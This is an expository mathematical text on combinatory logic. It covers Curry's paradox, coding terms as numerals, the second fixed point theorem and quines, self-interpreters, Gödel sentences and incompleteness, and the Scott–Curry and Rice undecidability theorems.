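In *Higher-order illative combinatory logic*, Czajka (2012) proved the consistency of a much stronger classical system, which also allows quantification over propositions and functions. He built a model in transfinitely many stages. Each stage may assign truth or falsity to more terms, without withdrawing earlier assignments, until nothing more changes. If Q is false, Curry's X cannot receive a value at any stage. If X were true, then PXQ, which equals X, would be true, and Q would follow. If X were false, PXQ would be true because its antecedent is false, so X would be true.

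In a naive logic, "if Rx, then Rx" holds for any R and x. In the restricted logic, one must first know that Rx is a proposition, which the term's syntax alone does not determine. This requirement adds work to every proof. Ordinary logic avoids the problem by separating formulas from other expressions before any proof begins.

### Restricting application

Simple types prevent X from arising, but they also rule out general recursion and require a separate identity function for each type.

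The types must also be a separate, limited set of expressions. Curry considered a theory in which any combinatory term could serve as a type, and in 1954 he spent more than four months trying to prove it consistent. He later proved it inconsistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the results he had proved along the way were still true, and he published them with the refutation.

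A less familiar restriction keeps application unrestricted but removes the combinators that duplicate an argument. With only B, C, K and I, the equation X = PXQ has no solution, by the same argument from length that showed variables have no fixed points. This restriction is closely related to giving up contraction, because the type of Smullyan's warbler, read as an implication, is the contraction axiom, (A → (A → B)) → (A → B). Curry's argument needs duplication twice, once to build X and once in the logic. If we remove it from the combinators, every calculation ends, so we lose recursion.

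### Using codes

In Curry's derivation, X and PXQ are equal, so one may replace the other anywhere. Suppose instead that sentences are texts, and that a predicate T, for "true", applies to their codes. A Curry sentence X would then be the conditional "if T⌜X⌝, then Q". This removes the equation between X and PXQ, but fixed points involving codes still allow self-reference. The argument now needs a principle connecting T⌜X⌝ with X. If the two are interchangeable for every sentence, T⌜X⌝ is interchangeable with "if T⌜X⌝, then Q", and the paradox returns. Alfred Tarski responded with a hierarchy of languages, each with a truth predicate only for sentences of the languages below it, so no language in the hierarchy can express truth for all of its own sentences.

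Even a weaker predicate leads to trouble. Let K⌜X⌝ mean that X is knowable, with K here a predicate and not the combinator, and suppose that

- X follows from K⌜X⌝, and
- whenever the theory proves X, it proves K⌜X⌝.

Let X be "if K⌜X⌝, then Q". Assume K⌜X⌝. The first principle gives X, and modus ponens gives Q, so by conditional proof the theory proves "if K⌜X⌝, then Q", which is X. By the second principle it proves K⌜X⌝, and therefore Q. A consistent theory that has ordinary logic and sentences like X must give up one of the two principles. For provability in arithmetic, the second principle holds but the first fails in general, and a similar argument then gives Löb's theorem instead of a contradiction.

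## How a term can refer to its own code

The argument about knowability depends on the assumption that there is a sentence X of the form "if ⌜X⌝ is knowable, then Q", which mentions its own code. It is not obvious that such a sentence exists, because a text that contained a complete copy of itself along with other text would be longer than itself. For terms, the *second fixed point theorem* states that for every combinator F there is a combinator X such that F⌜X⌝ = X. X contains the code of only one of its parts and computes its whole code from that.

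### Numbering the terms

Write #M for the number of a combinator M, and let

#S = 0

#K = 1

#(MN) = 2 + ⟨#M, #N⟩

where ⟨n, m⟩, for numbers n and m, is the number (n+m)(n+m+1)/2 + m. (Between terms, the same brackets still denote the ordered pair [z](zMN).) The formula comes from listing all pairs of numbers in the order (0,0), (1,0), (0,1), (2,0), (1,1), (0,2), and so on. Counting from 0, ⟨n, m⟩ is the position of (n, m) in this list. Since every pair occurs exactly once, every number belongs to exactly one combinator, and the combinators in order of their numbers begin S, K, SS, KS, SK, SSS, KK.

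For SKK, we first get #(SK) = 2 + ⟨0,1⟩ = 4, and then #(SKK) = 2 + ⟨4,1⟩ = 18.

The code ⌜M⌝ is the numeral for #M, so ⌜S⌝ is ⌜0⌝ and ⌜SKK⌝ is ⌜18⌝. The code depends on the term as written out in S and K, without abbreviations. Codes are long because the abstraction algorithm turns ⌜n+1⌝, which is ⟨f, ⌜n⌝⟩, into S(SI(Kf))(K⌜n⌝), which has eleven more symbols than ⌜n⌝. The term SKK has three symbols, and its code has 201 symbols.

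### No combinator can quote

Suppose that a combinator Q turned every combinator into its code, so that QM = ⌜M⌝. The terms KSK and S are equal, but #(KS) is 3, so #(KSK) is 2 + ⟨3,1⟩ = 13, while #S is 0. Then

⌜13⌝ = Q(KSK) = QS = ⌜0⌝,

and two different numerals would be equal. So no such Q exists, and adding one as a new constant would make the system inconsistent. Barendregt, in *Discriminating coded lambda terms*, gives the same argument for the lambda calculus, using II and I.

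Some programming languages, most famously Lisp, have a quoting command. Polonsky (2011), in *Axiomatizing the Quote*, points out that a language with such a command is not purely functional. Kavvos describes a theorem that Mitchell Wand proved in 1998 about a lambda calculus with reduction steps for quoting and evaluating. In that calculus, two terms are interchangeable in every context only if they are written the same way, apart from the names of bound variables. Replacing any part of a program with a faster equivalent could therefore change what some larger program does.

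### From the code back to the term

An *evaluator* is a combinator E that recovers a term from its code, meaning that E⌜M⌝ = M for every combinator M. Kleene constructed one for the lambda calculus in 1936. According to Barendregt, he first constructed one for terms made from S and K, and then translated between these and the closed lambda terms.

To build E, we have to recover n and m from ⟨n, m⟩. Start at (0,0) and move through the list of pairs, from (n, m) to (n−1, m+1) if n is not 0, and from (0, m) to (m+1, 0). After k moves we are at the pair in position k. A recursive definition of this walk, similar to the one for addition, gives combinators "left" and "right" with

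left⌜⟨n, m⟩⌝ = ⌜n⌝ and right⌜⟨n, m⟩⌝ = ⌜m⌝.

The evaluator then has to satisfy

Ex = xtS(xftK(E(left(xff))(E(right(xff))))).

Here xt tests whether x is 0, xft tests whether x is 1 once we know it is not 0, and xff is x−2. E returns S for 0 and K for 1. For any other number it splits x−2 into two codes, evaluates both, and applies the first result to the second. The equation is recursive, so a fixed-point combinator solves it. For example, 11 = ⟨3,1⟩ and 1 = ⟨1,0⟩, so

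E⌜13⌝ = E⌜3⌝(E⌜1⌝) = E⌜1⌝(E⌜0⌝)K = KSK.

Induction on the structure of M shows that E⌜M⌝ = M. If M is an application UV, then E⌜UV⌝ = E⌜U⌝(E⌜V⌝), which equals UV by the induction hypothesis for U and V.

We could also number variables, but no combinator E could evaluate them all. If E⌜x⌝ = x were provable, we could substitute y for x in the proof. The left side contains no variable, so it would stay the same, and E⌜x⌝ would equal both x and y.

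### Two combinators that work on codes

The proof of the theorem uses two operations on codes:

App⌜M⌝⌜N⌝ = ⌜MN⌝

Num⌜M⌝ = ⌜⌜M⌝⌝

App computes 2 + ⟨n, m⟩ from n and m. It needs only addition, because (n+m)(n+m+1)/2 is the sum of the numbers from 1 to n+m.

Num takes a numeral and returns the code of that numeral. The simplest case is Num⌜S⌝. Since ⌜S⌝ is ⌜0⌝, which is SKK, the result is ⌜18⌝. For larger numbers, we use the written form of ⌜n+1⌝ to get the code of one numeral from the code of the one before it:

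Num⌜0⌝ = ⌜I⌝

Num⌜n+1⌝ = App⌜S(SI(Kf))⌝(App⌜K⌝(Num⌜n⌝))

Num does not distinguish between equal terms, so it is not a quoting operation, though it resembles one. For example, σ⌜0⌝ and ⌜1⌝ are equal but written differently, and Num returns ⌜⌜1⌝⌝ for both. The result is the code of the number's standard numeral, whichever term the number came from. These codes grow very quickly, and #⌜1⌝ already has 33 digits.

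### The proof

Let F be any combinator, and let

W = [x]F(App x (Num x))

X = W⌜W⌝

W contains no variable, so it has a code. By the basic property of abstraction, with ⌜W⌝ in place of x,

X = F(App⌜W⌝(Num⌜W⌝)).

It remains to show that the argument of F here equals ⌜X⌝. The equation for Num turns Num⌜W⌝ into ⌜⌜W⌝⌝. The equation for App, with W as M and ⌜W⌝ as N, then gives

App⌜W⌝⌜⌜W⌝⌝ = ⌜W⌜W⌝⌝.

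X and W⌜W⌝ are the same term, symbol for symbol, so they have the same code, and the right-hand side is ⌜X⌝. Equality would not be enough, because equal terms can have different codes. Substituting ⌜X⌝ for the argument of F gives X = F⌜X⌝.

In the proof of the first theorem, we applied W to itself, so X was WW. Here we apply W to its own code, so X is W⌜W⌝, which is W followed by a numeral. The code of X must therefore combine the code of W with the code of that numeral. We already have the first, since it is ⌜W⌝ itself, and Num produces the second. If we left out Num and used App x x, we would get ⌜WW⌝, the code of a different term.

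Running a program on its own text also has practical uses. *Gems of Corrado Böhm* (Barendregt, 2018) describes the doctoral thesis in which Böhm designed a programming language around 1951 and wrote a compiler for it in the language itself. A simple interpreter can run this compiler, but slowly. When the compiler is run on its own text, it produces a machine-language compiler that runs fast and also produces fast programs.

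One might hope for a single combinator Z that does for this theorem what Y does for the first, with ZF = F⌜ZF⌝ for every F. There is none. Putting I and II for F would give ZI = ⌜ZI⌝ and Z(II) = ⌜Z(II)⌝. The left-hand sides are equal because II = I, but the right-hand sides are different numerals. Z must instead receive the code of F:

Z⌜F⌝ = F⌜Z⌜F⌝⌝

Mogensen (1992), in *Efficient self-interpretation in lambda calculus*, obtains such a Z from the theorem itself. Let G be [z][y](Ey(App z (Num y))), and let Z be a solution of Z = G⌜Z⌝. Then

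Z⌜F⌝ = G⌜Z⌝⌜F⌝ = E⌜F⌝(App⌜Z⌝(Num⌜F⌝)) = F⌜Z⌜F⌝⌝.

### Why the second theorem gives more

The first fixed point theorem for combinators follows from the second in one step. Given F, apply the second theorem to [x]F(Ex). This gives an X with

X = F(E⌜X⌝) = FX.

This shows that ordinary recursion is the special case in which F uses the code only by evaluating it. It is not an independent proof of the first theorem, because we used a fixed-point combinator to build E. Kavvos remarks that it is not at all evident whether one can derive the second theorem from the first.

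A function defined with the second theorem has access to its own complete text. It can still call itself through E, but it can also measure, search or change the text.

### A term equal to its own code

For F = I, the theorem gives an X with X = ⌜X⌝. The I in W does nothing here, so we can leave it out:

W = [x](App x (Num x))

X = W⌜W⌝

Douglas Hofstadter named programs that output their own text *quines*, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. X is a quine because it reduces to its own code. No term, including X, can be written the same way as its own code, because ⌜n⌝ has 11n + 3 symbols and a term that long has a number far greater than n.

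*Universality and quines* compares a term like W⌜W⌝ with a three-line Python program. The first line stores the text of the other two as a list. The second prints the list with its quotation marks, which reproduces the first line. The third prints the stored lines without quotation marks, which reproduces the rest. W⌜W⌝ also uses its data, the numeral ⌜W⌝, twice, because App x (Num x) uses it once as it is and once through Num.

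### A term equal to its own size

No combinator maps every term to its number of symbols, but one can compute this number from the code:

size x = xt⌜1⌝(xft⌜1⌝(plus(size(left(xff)))(size(right(xff)))))

The definition of size has the same form as that of E. S and K each count as 1, and the size of an application is the sum of the sizes of its parts, so size⌜SKK⌝ = ⌜3⌝. Polonsky defines a similar combinator that also counts each application, so it would give 5 for SKK.

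Now let F be size. The theorem gives

X = size⌜X⌝,

so X equals the numeral for the number of symbols in X. We can even say what the number is. X consists of W and ⌜W⌝, so if W has w symbols, X has w + 11·#W + 3.

Call this number k. Then X = ⌜k⌝, but ⌜k⌝ is not itself a solution, because it has 11k + 3 symbols and so size⌜⌜k⌝⌝ = ⌜11k + 3⌝. Whether a term solves F⌜X⌝ = X therefore depends on how it is written as well as its value.

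Geuvers (2015), in *Self-interpretation in Lambda Calculus*, uses the theorem for a program that modifies itself. Let T be any combinator that takes the text of a program and a number, and let

F = [p][x](even x (σx)(Tpx)),

where "even" tests whether a number is even. The theorem gives a P that adds 1 to an even number and returns T⌜P⌝⌜k⌝ for an odd number k. T could, for example, change some part of the text and use E to run the new version on k.

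### Kleene's second recursion theorem

Kleene proved the theorem in 1938 for computable functions on numbers. Suppose that every program has a number, and let {e}(x) be the output of program e for the input x. If the program never stops, {e}(x) is undefined. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, states what the numbering must satisfy. For every computable function, including those undefined for some inputs, there is a program e. There is also a computable function s that builds the first of a program's inputs into its text:

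{s(e, y)}(x) = {e}(y, x)

The theorem then says that for every computable function f there is a number z with

{z}(x) = f(z, x) for every x.

For the proof, note that f(s(t, t), x) is a computable function of t and x, so it has a program e. Let z be s(e, e). Then

{z}(x) = {s(e, e)}(x) = {e}(e, x) = f(s(e, e), x) = f(z, x).

This is the proof for combinators in a different notation. Building a number into the text of a program means writing its numeral after the program, so s(e, y) corresponds to App e (Num y). Therefore s(t, t) corresponds to App x (Num x), the number e to the code of W, and z to the code of X. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* (2016) describes f as a blueprint for what a program should do with its own code.

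Kleene proved the theorem in the last two lines of a section of a short paper, and on the next page used it to study notations for infinite ordinal numbers. When students asked how he had found it, he said he "fiddled around" with the equation for s. Moschovakis suspects that Kleene may have been guided by similar results in the lambda calculus.

If f(z, x) is z, program z outputs its own number for every input. *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* connects this with John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines. Such machines seem impossible because one would have to know the finished machine's description before building it, but the theorem provides that description. Moschovakis proves a version for Turing machines in which, for any alphabet of at least three symbols, some machine starts on a blank tape and prints its own table of instructions.

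*Kleene's second recursion theorem* (2012) proves another common form of the theorem: for every computable function h from numbers to numbers, there is an e such that programs e and h(e) compute the same function. This follows from the first form by letting f(e, x) be {h(e)}(x). For example, if h adds 1, then programs e and e + 1 compute the same function for some e. For combinators, if F is [x]E(σx), then X = E(σ⌜X⌝), so X equals the combinator immediately after it in the list S, K, SS, KS, ….

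Kleene's first recursion theorem applies to definitions that use only a function's values. It always gives the least solution, which every other solution extends. Kavvos notes that the second recursion theorem does not always give the least solution.

The second theorem also depends on the numbering. *Kleene's Two Kinds of Recursion* mentions numberings of the computable functions for which the theorem fails. The June 2026 preprint *Gödel coding on fibrations and geminal categories* treats the lambda calculus version as one case of a general fixed point theorem about codings.

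### What a coding has to provide

The proof above works for any function that assigns a combinator ⌜M⌝ to each combinator M, provided that App and Num exist for that function, so the codes do not have to be numerals. Smullyan called such a coding *admissible*.

The theorem can hold even when codes carry no information about the terms they encode. Suppose every term has the same code, K. Then K works as App, since KKK = K, and I works as Num. The theorem holds because FK is a solution for every F. An evaluator is impossible, because it would have to turn K into every combinator.

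Smullyan asked whether an admissible coding always has an evaluator, whether being able to put codes together implies being able to take them apart, and whether the reverse holds. Polonsky shows that the answer to all three is no. In one of his examples, each code contains a list, as long as the term is large, of answers to cases of the halting problem, the question of which programs stop. A combinator can take a code apart by shortening the list, but no combinator can put codes together in general, because that would require finding new answers.

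Dana Scott suggested a very simple coding:

⌜S⌝ is KS, ⌜K⌝ is KK, and ⌜MN⌝ is S⌜M⌝⌜N⌝.

S itself serves as App. Applying a code to I, or to any other term, evaluates it, since ⌜M⌝z = M for every z. But for the same reason the code doesn't preserve enough information. The codes of KSK and S both return S for every argument, and no combinator can distinguish them. Polonsky fixes this by changing the codes of S and K to [z](zS) and [z](zK). The code now applies z to each S or K, so applying the code to I still evaluates it, but a different choice of z makes it possible to recover the two parts of an application. In this coding the code of SKK has 20 symbols instead of 201.

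### Mogensen's self-interpreter

The lambda calculus has bound variables, and a coding by numbers has to keep track of their names. Torben Mogensen avoided this by letting a variable stand for itself. His coding is

⌜x⌝ = λabc.ax

⌜MN⌝ = λabc.b⌜M⌝⌜N⌝

⌜λx.M⌝ = λabc.c(λx.⌜M⌝)

where λabc abbreviates three abstractions in a row. A code takes three functions, one for each kind of term, and uses the one that fits. All codes are in normal form, and they are only about seven times as long as the terms they represent. The usual coding by numbers and Church numerals grows at least exponentially.

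Mogensen's evaluator, or *self-interpreter*, supplies the three functions:

E = Y(λe.λm.m(λx.x)(λm.λn.(em)(en))(λm.λv.e(mv)))

The function for variables returns the variable. The one for applications evaluates both parts and applies the first result to the second. The one for abstractions returns a function of v that puts v in place of the bound variable and then evaluates the body. For λx.xx, this gives

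E⌜λx.xx⌝ = λv.E⌜vv⌝ = λv.(E⌜v⌝)(E⌜v⌝) = λv.vv,

which is the original term with a different name for its variable.

Mogensen tested the interpreter on Ackermann's function. The interpreter took about 35 times as long as direct calculation, which he compares to the usual difference between interpreted and compiled programming languages. A second program, which turns the code of a term into the code of its normal form, took about 50 times as long.

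Because variables stand for themselves, E also works for terms with free variables. For the same reason, no term D can compare the codes of all terms. If D⌜x⌝⌜y⌝ were f for two different variables, substituting x for y would give D⌜x⌝⌜x⌝ = f, although the codes are now the same. Barendregt constructs a term that compares the codes of closed terms, and notes that terms with free variables have to be coded by numbers instead.

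The proof of the second fixed point theorem uses App and Num, so both need new definitions for this coding. App is λmn.λabc.bmn. For Num, Mogensen gives a recursive definition with a case for each kind of term. To get the code of ⌜MN⌝, for example, Num builds the code of λabc.b⌜M⌝⌜N⌝ from the codes of ⌜M⌝ and ⌜N⌝. The rest of the proof is as before, and X now reduces to F⌜X⌝ by forward steps alone. Mogensen left out F to get a term that reduces to its own code. The term was too long to print, but he confirmed the result by reducing it on a computer.

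## Gödel sentences for a set of terms

Suppose the F in the second fixed point theorem is a test that takes the code of a term and returns t or f. The theorem then gives a term X that equals the result of the test on X's own code. Kurt Gödel used a similar self-referential sentence in 1931 to show that some truths of arithmetic cannot be proved from the usual axioms. For combinators the argument takes only a few lines, and variants of it show that no general method can answer most questions about what a term equals. In this section, "term" means a combinator, except in one example with variables.

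### Representing a set

Every number belongs to exactly one combinator, so a set D of numbers is also a set of terms, and "M is in D" will mean that #M is in D. A combinator G *weakly represents* D if, for every M,

G⌜M⌝ = t exactly when M is in D.

When M is not in D, G⌜M⌝ may be f, some other term, or a term with no normal form. G *fully represents* D if, in addition, G⌜M⌝ = f for every M outside D.

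D can be fully represented exactly when an algorithm can decide whether a term is in D. If there is such an algorithm, some combinator G computes its answers, since S and K can express every computable function. Conversely, given G, we can decide whether M is in D by going through all proofs from the equations for S and K until we find a proof of G⌜M⌝ = t or G⌜M⌝ = f, one of which always exists.

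Weak representation amounts to having an algorithm that lists the members of D, in any order and with repetitions allowed. Given G, we go through all proofs and write down M whenever one of them proves G⌜M⌝ = t. In the other direction, suppose that g⌜0⌝, g⌜1⌝, g⌜2⌝, … are the codes of the members of D, and that "eq" tests whether two numerals are equal. A fixed-point combinator gives a term "find" with

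find x k = eq(gk)x t (find x (σk)),

and we let G be [x](find x⌜0⌝). If M is on the list, G⌜M⌝ = t. If it is not, always reducing the leftmost reducible part leads from one call of "find" to the next forever, so G⌜M⌝ has no normal form and cannot equal t. (For the empty set, which has nothing to list, Kf will do.)

The set of terms with at most 1000 symbols is fully representable, because the combinator "size" from the last section computes the number of symbols in a term from its code. The evaluator E weakly represents the set of terms equal to t without a search, since E⌜M⌝ = M.

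### The Gödel sentence

A *Gödel sentence* for D is a term X such that

X = t exactly when X is in D.

Every weakly representable set D of terms has a Gödel sentence. If G weakly represents D, the second fixed point theorem gives a term X with X = G⌜X⌝. Since G⌜X⌝ = t exactly when X is in D, X = t exactly when X is in D.

For example, let G test whether a term has at most 1000 symbols. The theorem gives an X of the form W⌜W⌝, and the numeral ⌜W⌝ alone has far more than 1000 symbols, so G⌜X⌝ = f and X = f. If G instead tests for more than 1000 symbols, the theorem gives a different X, which is also long, so X = t.

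The definition only requires two facts about X to agree. KS is a Gödel sentence for the set of even numbers because KS does not equal t and its number, 3, is not even. Smullyan, in *Languages in which self reference is possible*, makes the same point about sentences that are true exactly when they belong to a set W, writing that such a sentence attributes membership in W to itself only "in a purely extensional sense". He uses "Gödel sentence" more narrowly than this report does. He calls the sentence a *Tarski sentence* for W, and a Gödel sentence only if W is the set of expressions that some system does not prove.

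The only set of terms with no Gödel sentence is the set of all terms that do not equal t. If D has no Gödel sentence, then for every M exactly one of "M = t" and "M is in D" holds, so D must be that set. For weakly representable sets, the fixed point theorem adds a method for constructing a Gödel sentence from G, along with the equation X = G⌜X⌝.

### No term decides truth

The one important exception is the set of terms that are not true, where a term is called true when it equals t. *This set is not even weakly representable.* If it were, it would have a Gödel sentence X, and X would equal t exactly when X did not equal t.

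Therefore, no combinator fully represents the set of true terms. If a combinator G did, then [x]N(Gx), where N is negation, would return t for exactly the terms that are not true. So an algorithm can list the true terms, but no algorithm can list the terms that are not true or decide whether a given term is true.

We saw earlier that no combinator V can return t for truth values and f for all other terms. G also fails, even though it receives the complete text of its argument as a code, which V does not.

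The proof assumes only that G weakly represents the set, but one obvious candidate does not. Let G be [x]N(Ex), which evaluates a term and negates the result. Its fixed point satisfies X = N(E⌜X⌝) = NX, so X is the liar again. There is no contradiction, because G does not return t for every term that is not true. For example, Kt is not true, but G returns N(Kt) = Kt for it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a version of the theorem for equations. Its coding assigns the numbers 1 to 5 to the symbols S, K, = and the two parentheses, and reads a string of symbols as a decimal number, so both terms and equations have codes. No combinator fully represents the set of all true equations, since a test for true equations could also test whether M = t. The set is still weakly representable, because we can list all proofs.

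### A true statement without a proof

The system given by the equations for S and K can prove that two terms are equal, but it cannot express that they are unequal. *Lambda Calculus and Combinators, an Introduction* describes an extension, CLw⁺, that can. CLw⁺ uses first-order logic with equality, and its axioms are S ≠ K and the two equations for all x, y and z. It proves exactly the same equations as the original system. It proves t ≠ f, because t = f would make S and K equal. By the liar argument, it also proves YN ≠ t.

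Is there a system of this kind that proves every true statement of the form M ≠ t? Suppose that a system meets two conditions:

- An algorithm can check whether a given text is a proof in the system.
- The system is *sound*, meaning here that whenever it proves M ≠ t, M really is different from t.

Let D be the set of terms M for which the system proves M ≠ t. We can list D by going through all texts in order of length and checking each one, so D is weakly representable. Let X be a Gödel sentence for it, so that

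X = t exactly when the system proves X ≠ t.

If the system proved X ≠ t, then X would equal t, and the system would have proved something false. By soundness this cannot happen. So the system does not prove X ≠ t, and therefore X does not equal t. *The statement X ≠ t is true, and the system cannot prove it.*

Both conditions are necessary. A system that proves every statement has checkable proofs, but then D contains all terms and X = t, so the system proves the falsehood X ≠ t. If we instead take every true statement of the form M ≠ t as an axiom, the system is sound and proves every true statement of this form. But no algorithm can recognise its proofs, because one that could would let us list the terms not equal to t, which is impossible.

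Adding X ≠ t as a new axiom does not help either. The new system is still sound and its proofs are still checkable, so it has its own Gödel sentence and a new unprovable truth.

CLw⁺ also cannot prove some true statements that involve no self-reference. Let Ω be SII(SII). *Lambda Calculus & Combinatory Logic* observes that the lambda terms corresponding to Ωt and Ωf are unequal, but that adding the equation Ωt = Ωf to the lambda calculus does not make it inconsistent. The same must be true for combinators, because the lambda calculus proves every equation that follows from the equations for S and K. So CLw⁺ cannot prove Ωt ≠ Ωf. One could add this statement as an axiom, but the argument from Gödel sentences applies to every system that meets the two conditions, whatever axioms we have added.

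### Consistency instead of soundness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states the first incompleteness theorem for all consistent systems that contain a certain amount of arithmetic, and credits this generality to Rosser's 1936 improvement. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its negation, but it may prove falsehoods.

A consistent system that extends CLw⁺ is sound in the sense above for statements of the form M ≠ t. If it proved M ≠ t when M equals t, it would also prove M = t, because it proves every true equation, and would therefore be inconsistent. If its proofs are also checkable, it cannot prove X ≠ t for its Gödel sentence X.

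This leaves open whether it might prove the false equation X = t. To exclude that too, we can carry Rosser's idea over to combinators. Let R be a combinator that goes through the proofs of the system until it finds one that proves either M = t or M ≠ t. R⌜M⌝ is t if this proof is of M = t, f if it is of M ≠ t, and has no normal form if there is no such proof. Now take a different X, with

X = N(R⌜X⌝).

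If the system proves X = t, then by consistency it does not prove X ≠ t, so R⌜X⌝ = t and X = f. The system proves every true equation, so it proves X = f, and with X = t this gives t = f. But the system also proves t ≠ f, which is a contradiction. If instead the system proves X ≠ t, then R⌜X⌝ = f and X = t, so the system also proves X = t, which is again a contradiction. A consistent system therefore proves neither X = t nor X ≠ t.

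*Lambda Calculus & Combinatory Logic* expresses this by calling the theory *essentially incomplete*, meaning that every consistent extension leaves some statement P = Q neither proved nor refuted. The slides omit the condition that the extension's proofs must be checkable. Without this condition the claim is false, because the set of all statements that hold in a given model of CLw⁺ is consistent and, for each statement, contains either it or its negation.

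### The Scott–Curry theorem

The result about whether a term equals t extends to other classes of terms. A class of terms is *closed under equality* if, whenever it contains M, it also contains every term equal to M. It is *non-trivial* if it contains some terms but not all. The *Scott–Curry theorem* implies that no non-trivial class closed under equality is decidable. Dana Scott proved the theorem in lectures at Berkeley in 1962–63, and Curry independently found a slightly less general version.

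For the proof, suppose that H decides the class, so that H⌜M⌝ is t if M is in the class and f if it is not. Choose a term M₀ in the class and a term M₁ outside it. The second fixed point theorem, applied to [x](HxM₁M₀), gives a term X with

X = H⌜X⌝M₁M₀.

If X is in the class, then H⌜X⌝ = t, so X = M₁. Since M₁ is outside the class and the class is closed under equality, X is also outside. If X is outside the class, then H⌜X⌝ = f, so X = M₀. Since M₀ is in the class, X is also in it, again by closure. Both cases are contradictory, so no such H exists.

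If the decision term puts X in the class, X equals a term outside it; otherwise, X equals a term inside it. The proof therefore needs a term inside the class and a term outside it, which is why the class must be non-trivial. Kt and Kf decide the two trivial classes.

Closure under equality is just as important. The class of terms with at most 1000 symbols is non-trivial and decidable, but it is not closed, since many longer terms equal S or K. With S as M₀ and ⌜100⌝, which has 1103 symbols, as M₁, the term X is again of the form W⌜W⌝ and is too long to be in the class, so H⌜X⌝ = f and X = S. This is not a contradiction, because a term outside the class can equal a term in it.

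The same distinction applies to normal forms. An algorithm can decide whether a term *is* in normal form by looking for parts of the form KMN or SMNP. No algorithm can decide whether a term *has* a normal form, because equal terms either all have one or all lack one, and I has one while Ω does not. Equality is also undecidable, because an algorithm for it would decide the class of terms equal to I.

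Saarland University's *Library Scott* contains a machine-checked proof for a lambda calculus that evaluates every argument before passing it to a function. The equation for X needs a small change in this calculus because M₀ or M₁ may be a term like Ω, whose evaluation never ends, and then H⌜X⌝M₁M₀ would never reach the choice between them. The proof therefore wraps each in an abstraction, which counts as already evaluated, and applies the chosen one to I to unwrap it. As above, it assumes that the class is closed under equality and that there is one closed term in the class and one outside.

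### Separating two classes

Hindley and Seldin prove a stronger statement. Let A and B be non-empty classes of terms, both closed under equality. Then no combinator H returns t on A, f on B, and either t or f on every other term. The proof is almost the same. Given M₀ in A and M₁ in B, there is a term X such that X = H⌜X⌝M₁M₀. If H⌜X⌝ = t, then X equals M₁ and is in B, so H⌜X⌝ = f. If H⌜X⌝ = f, then X equals M₀ and is in A, so H⌜X⌝ = t.

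H must return a truth value on every term, but outside A and B it can be either one. For example, let A be the terms equal to t and B the terms equal to f. The evaluator returns t on A and f on B, but it returns no truth value on many other terms. The theorem shows that if we assign truth values to those terms, the resulting function is not a combinator, whichever values we choose.

It also shows that a stronger logic would not make truth decidable. For any consistent extension of CLw⁺, the class of terms M for which the extension proves M = t is closed under equality, because the extension proves all true equations. The class contains t but not f, so it is undecidable. The argument does not require the extension's proofs to be checkable. This is the other half of the statement in *Lambda Calculus & Combinatory Logic*, which calls the theory *essentially undecidable*.

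### A combinator has one value or infinitely many

The undecidability of classes of terms also restricts how many values a combinator can take when it is applied to terms instead of codes. Corrado Böhm conjectured, and Barendregt proved, that every combinator F takes either one value or infinitely many, counting equal values as one. Hindley and Seldin give this as an exercise on their theorem.

Suppose that F took exactly n different values A₁, …, Aₙ, with n at least 2. For any M, we could search through all proofs until we found a proof that FM = Aᵢ for some i. The search would always end, because FM equals one of the values, and it could find only one i, because the values are unequal. We could therefore decide whether FM = A₁. But the terms M with FM = A₁ form a non-trivial class that is closed under equality, since FM = FM′ whenever M = M′. This class is undecidable by the Scott–Curry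 theorem, which contradicts the assumption about F.

No combinator takes exactly two values, though Kt takes one and I takes infinitely many. A combinator that returns a truth value for every term therefore returns the same one every time. In particular, the proposed combinator V cannot recognise truth values. This restriction does not apply to tests on codes, because they can return different results for equal terms.

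### Predicate logic

Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm decides which lambda terms are equal. He used this to settle David Hilbert's *Entscheidungsproblem*, which asked for an algorithm that decides which formulas of first-order logic are provable. According to Hindley and Seldin, Church translated the axioms and rules for equality of lambda terms into eight formulas about the numbers that encode terms. The implication from these eight formulas to a certain formula E(m, n) is provable in first-order logic exactly when m and n represent the numbers of two equal terms. An algorithm that decides provability would therefore also decide equality, so no such algorithm exists.

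With combinators the translation is shorter, because the equations for S and K are already formulas of first-order logic with equality. For terms M and N, consider the formula

"if Kxy = x for all x and y, and Sxyz = xz(yz) for all x, y and z, then M = N".

If M = N follows from the equations for S and K, then logic proves this formula. Conversely, if logic proves it, then CLw⁺ proves M = N, and since CLw⁺ proves no new equations, M = N follows from the equations for S and K. A method for deciding which formulas are provable would therefore also decide which terms are equal, which no method can do.

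### Where the theorem fails

Church's original system, now called the λI-calculus, allows λx.M only if x occurs in M. Equality between its terms is still undecidable, but Hindley and Seldin point out in an exercise that the general theorem is false for it. Reduction in this system never loses a free variable, so equal terms have the same free variables. The class of terms in which y is free is therefore closed under equality, and it is also non-trivial and decidable by reading the term.

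With K, this class is no longer closed, since Kxy = x. The proof of the Scott–Curry theorem also depends on discarding arguments, because H⌜X⌝ has to select one of M₁ and M₀ and drop the other. If M₁ contains y and M₀ doesn't, no λI-term can do this, because every function in the λI-calculus must use its argument, so a term that contains both M₁ and M₀ will keep the y.

### Rice's theorem

Programmers usually meet this kind of result as Rice's theorem, which Arbital's *Proof of Rice's theorem* states for Turing machines. If the machines are numbered and a set A of functions contains some but not all of the functions that machines compute, then no machine can take the number of a machine as input and decide whether that machine computes a function in A. The functions may be undefined for some inputs. The theorem covers properties such as "stops on every input" and "returns 0 for the input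 5". It does not cover "has fewer than 20 states" or "stops on the input 5 within 100 steps", because two machines that compute the same function can differ in these properties.

Rice's theorem thus requires a class of machines to be closed under computing the same function, while the Scott–Curry theorem requires a class of combinators to be closed under equality. Equal combinators compute the same function, so any class that depends only on the function is also closed under equality. The Scott–Curry theorem therefore contains a version of Rice's theorem for combinators, but it also covers classes that depend on more than the function. For example, SK(KK) and SKK both compute the identity but are not equal, so the class of terms equal to SKK is not closed under computing the same function. Rice's theorem does not cover this class, but the Scott–Curry theorem shows that it is undecidable.

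Textbooks generally prove Rice's theorem from the undecidability of some other problem. Suppose that A does not include the function that is undefined everywhere, and that machine a computes a function in A. For any machine p and input n, we can build a machine that runs p on n, ignores the result, and then does what a does. This machine computes a function in A exactly when p stops on n, so a decision procedure for A would solve the halting problem. If A includes the function that is undefined everywhere, we apply the same argument to the functions outside A.

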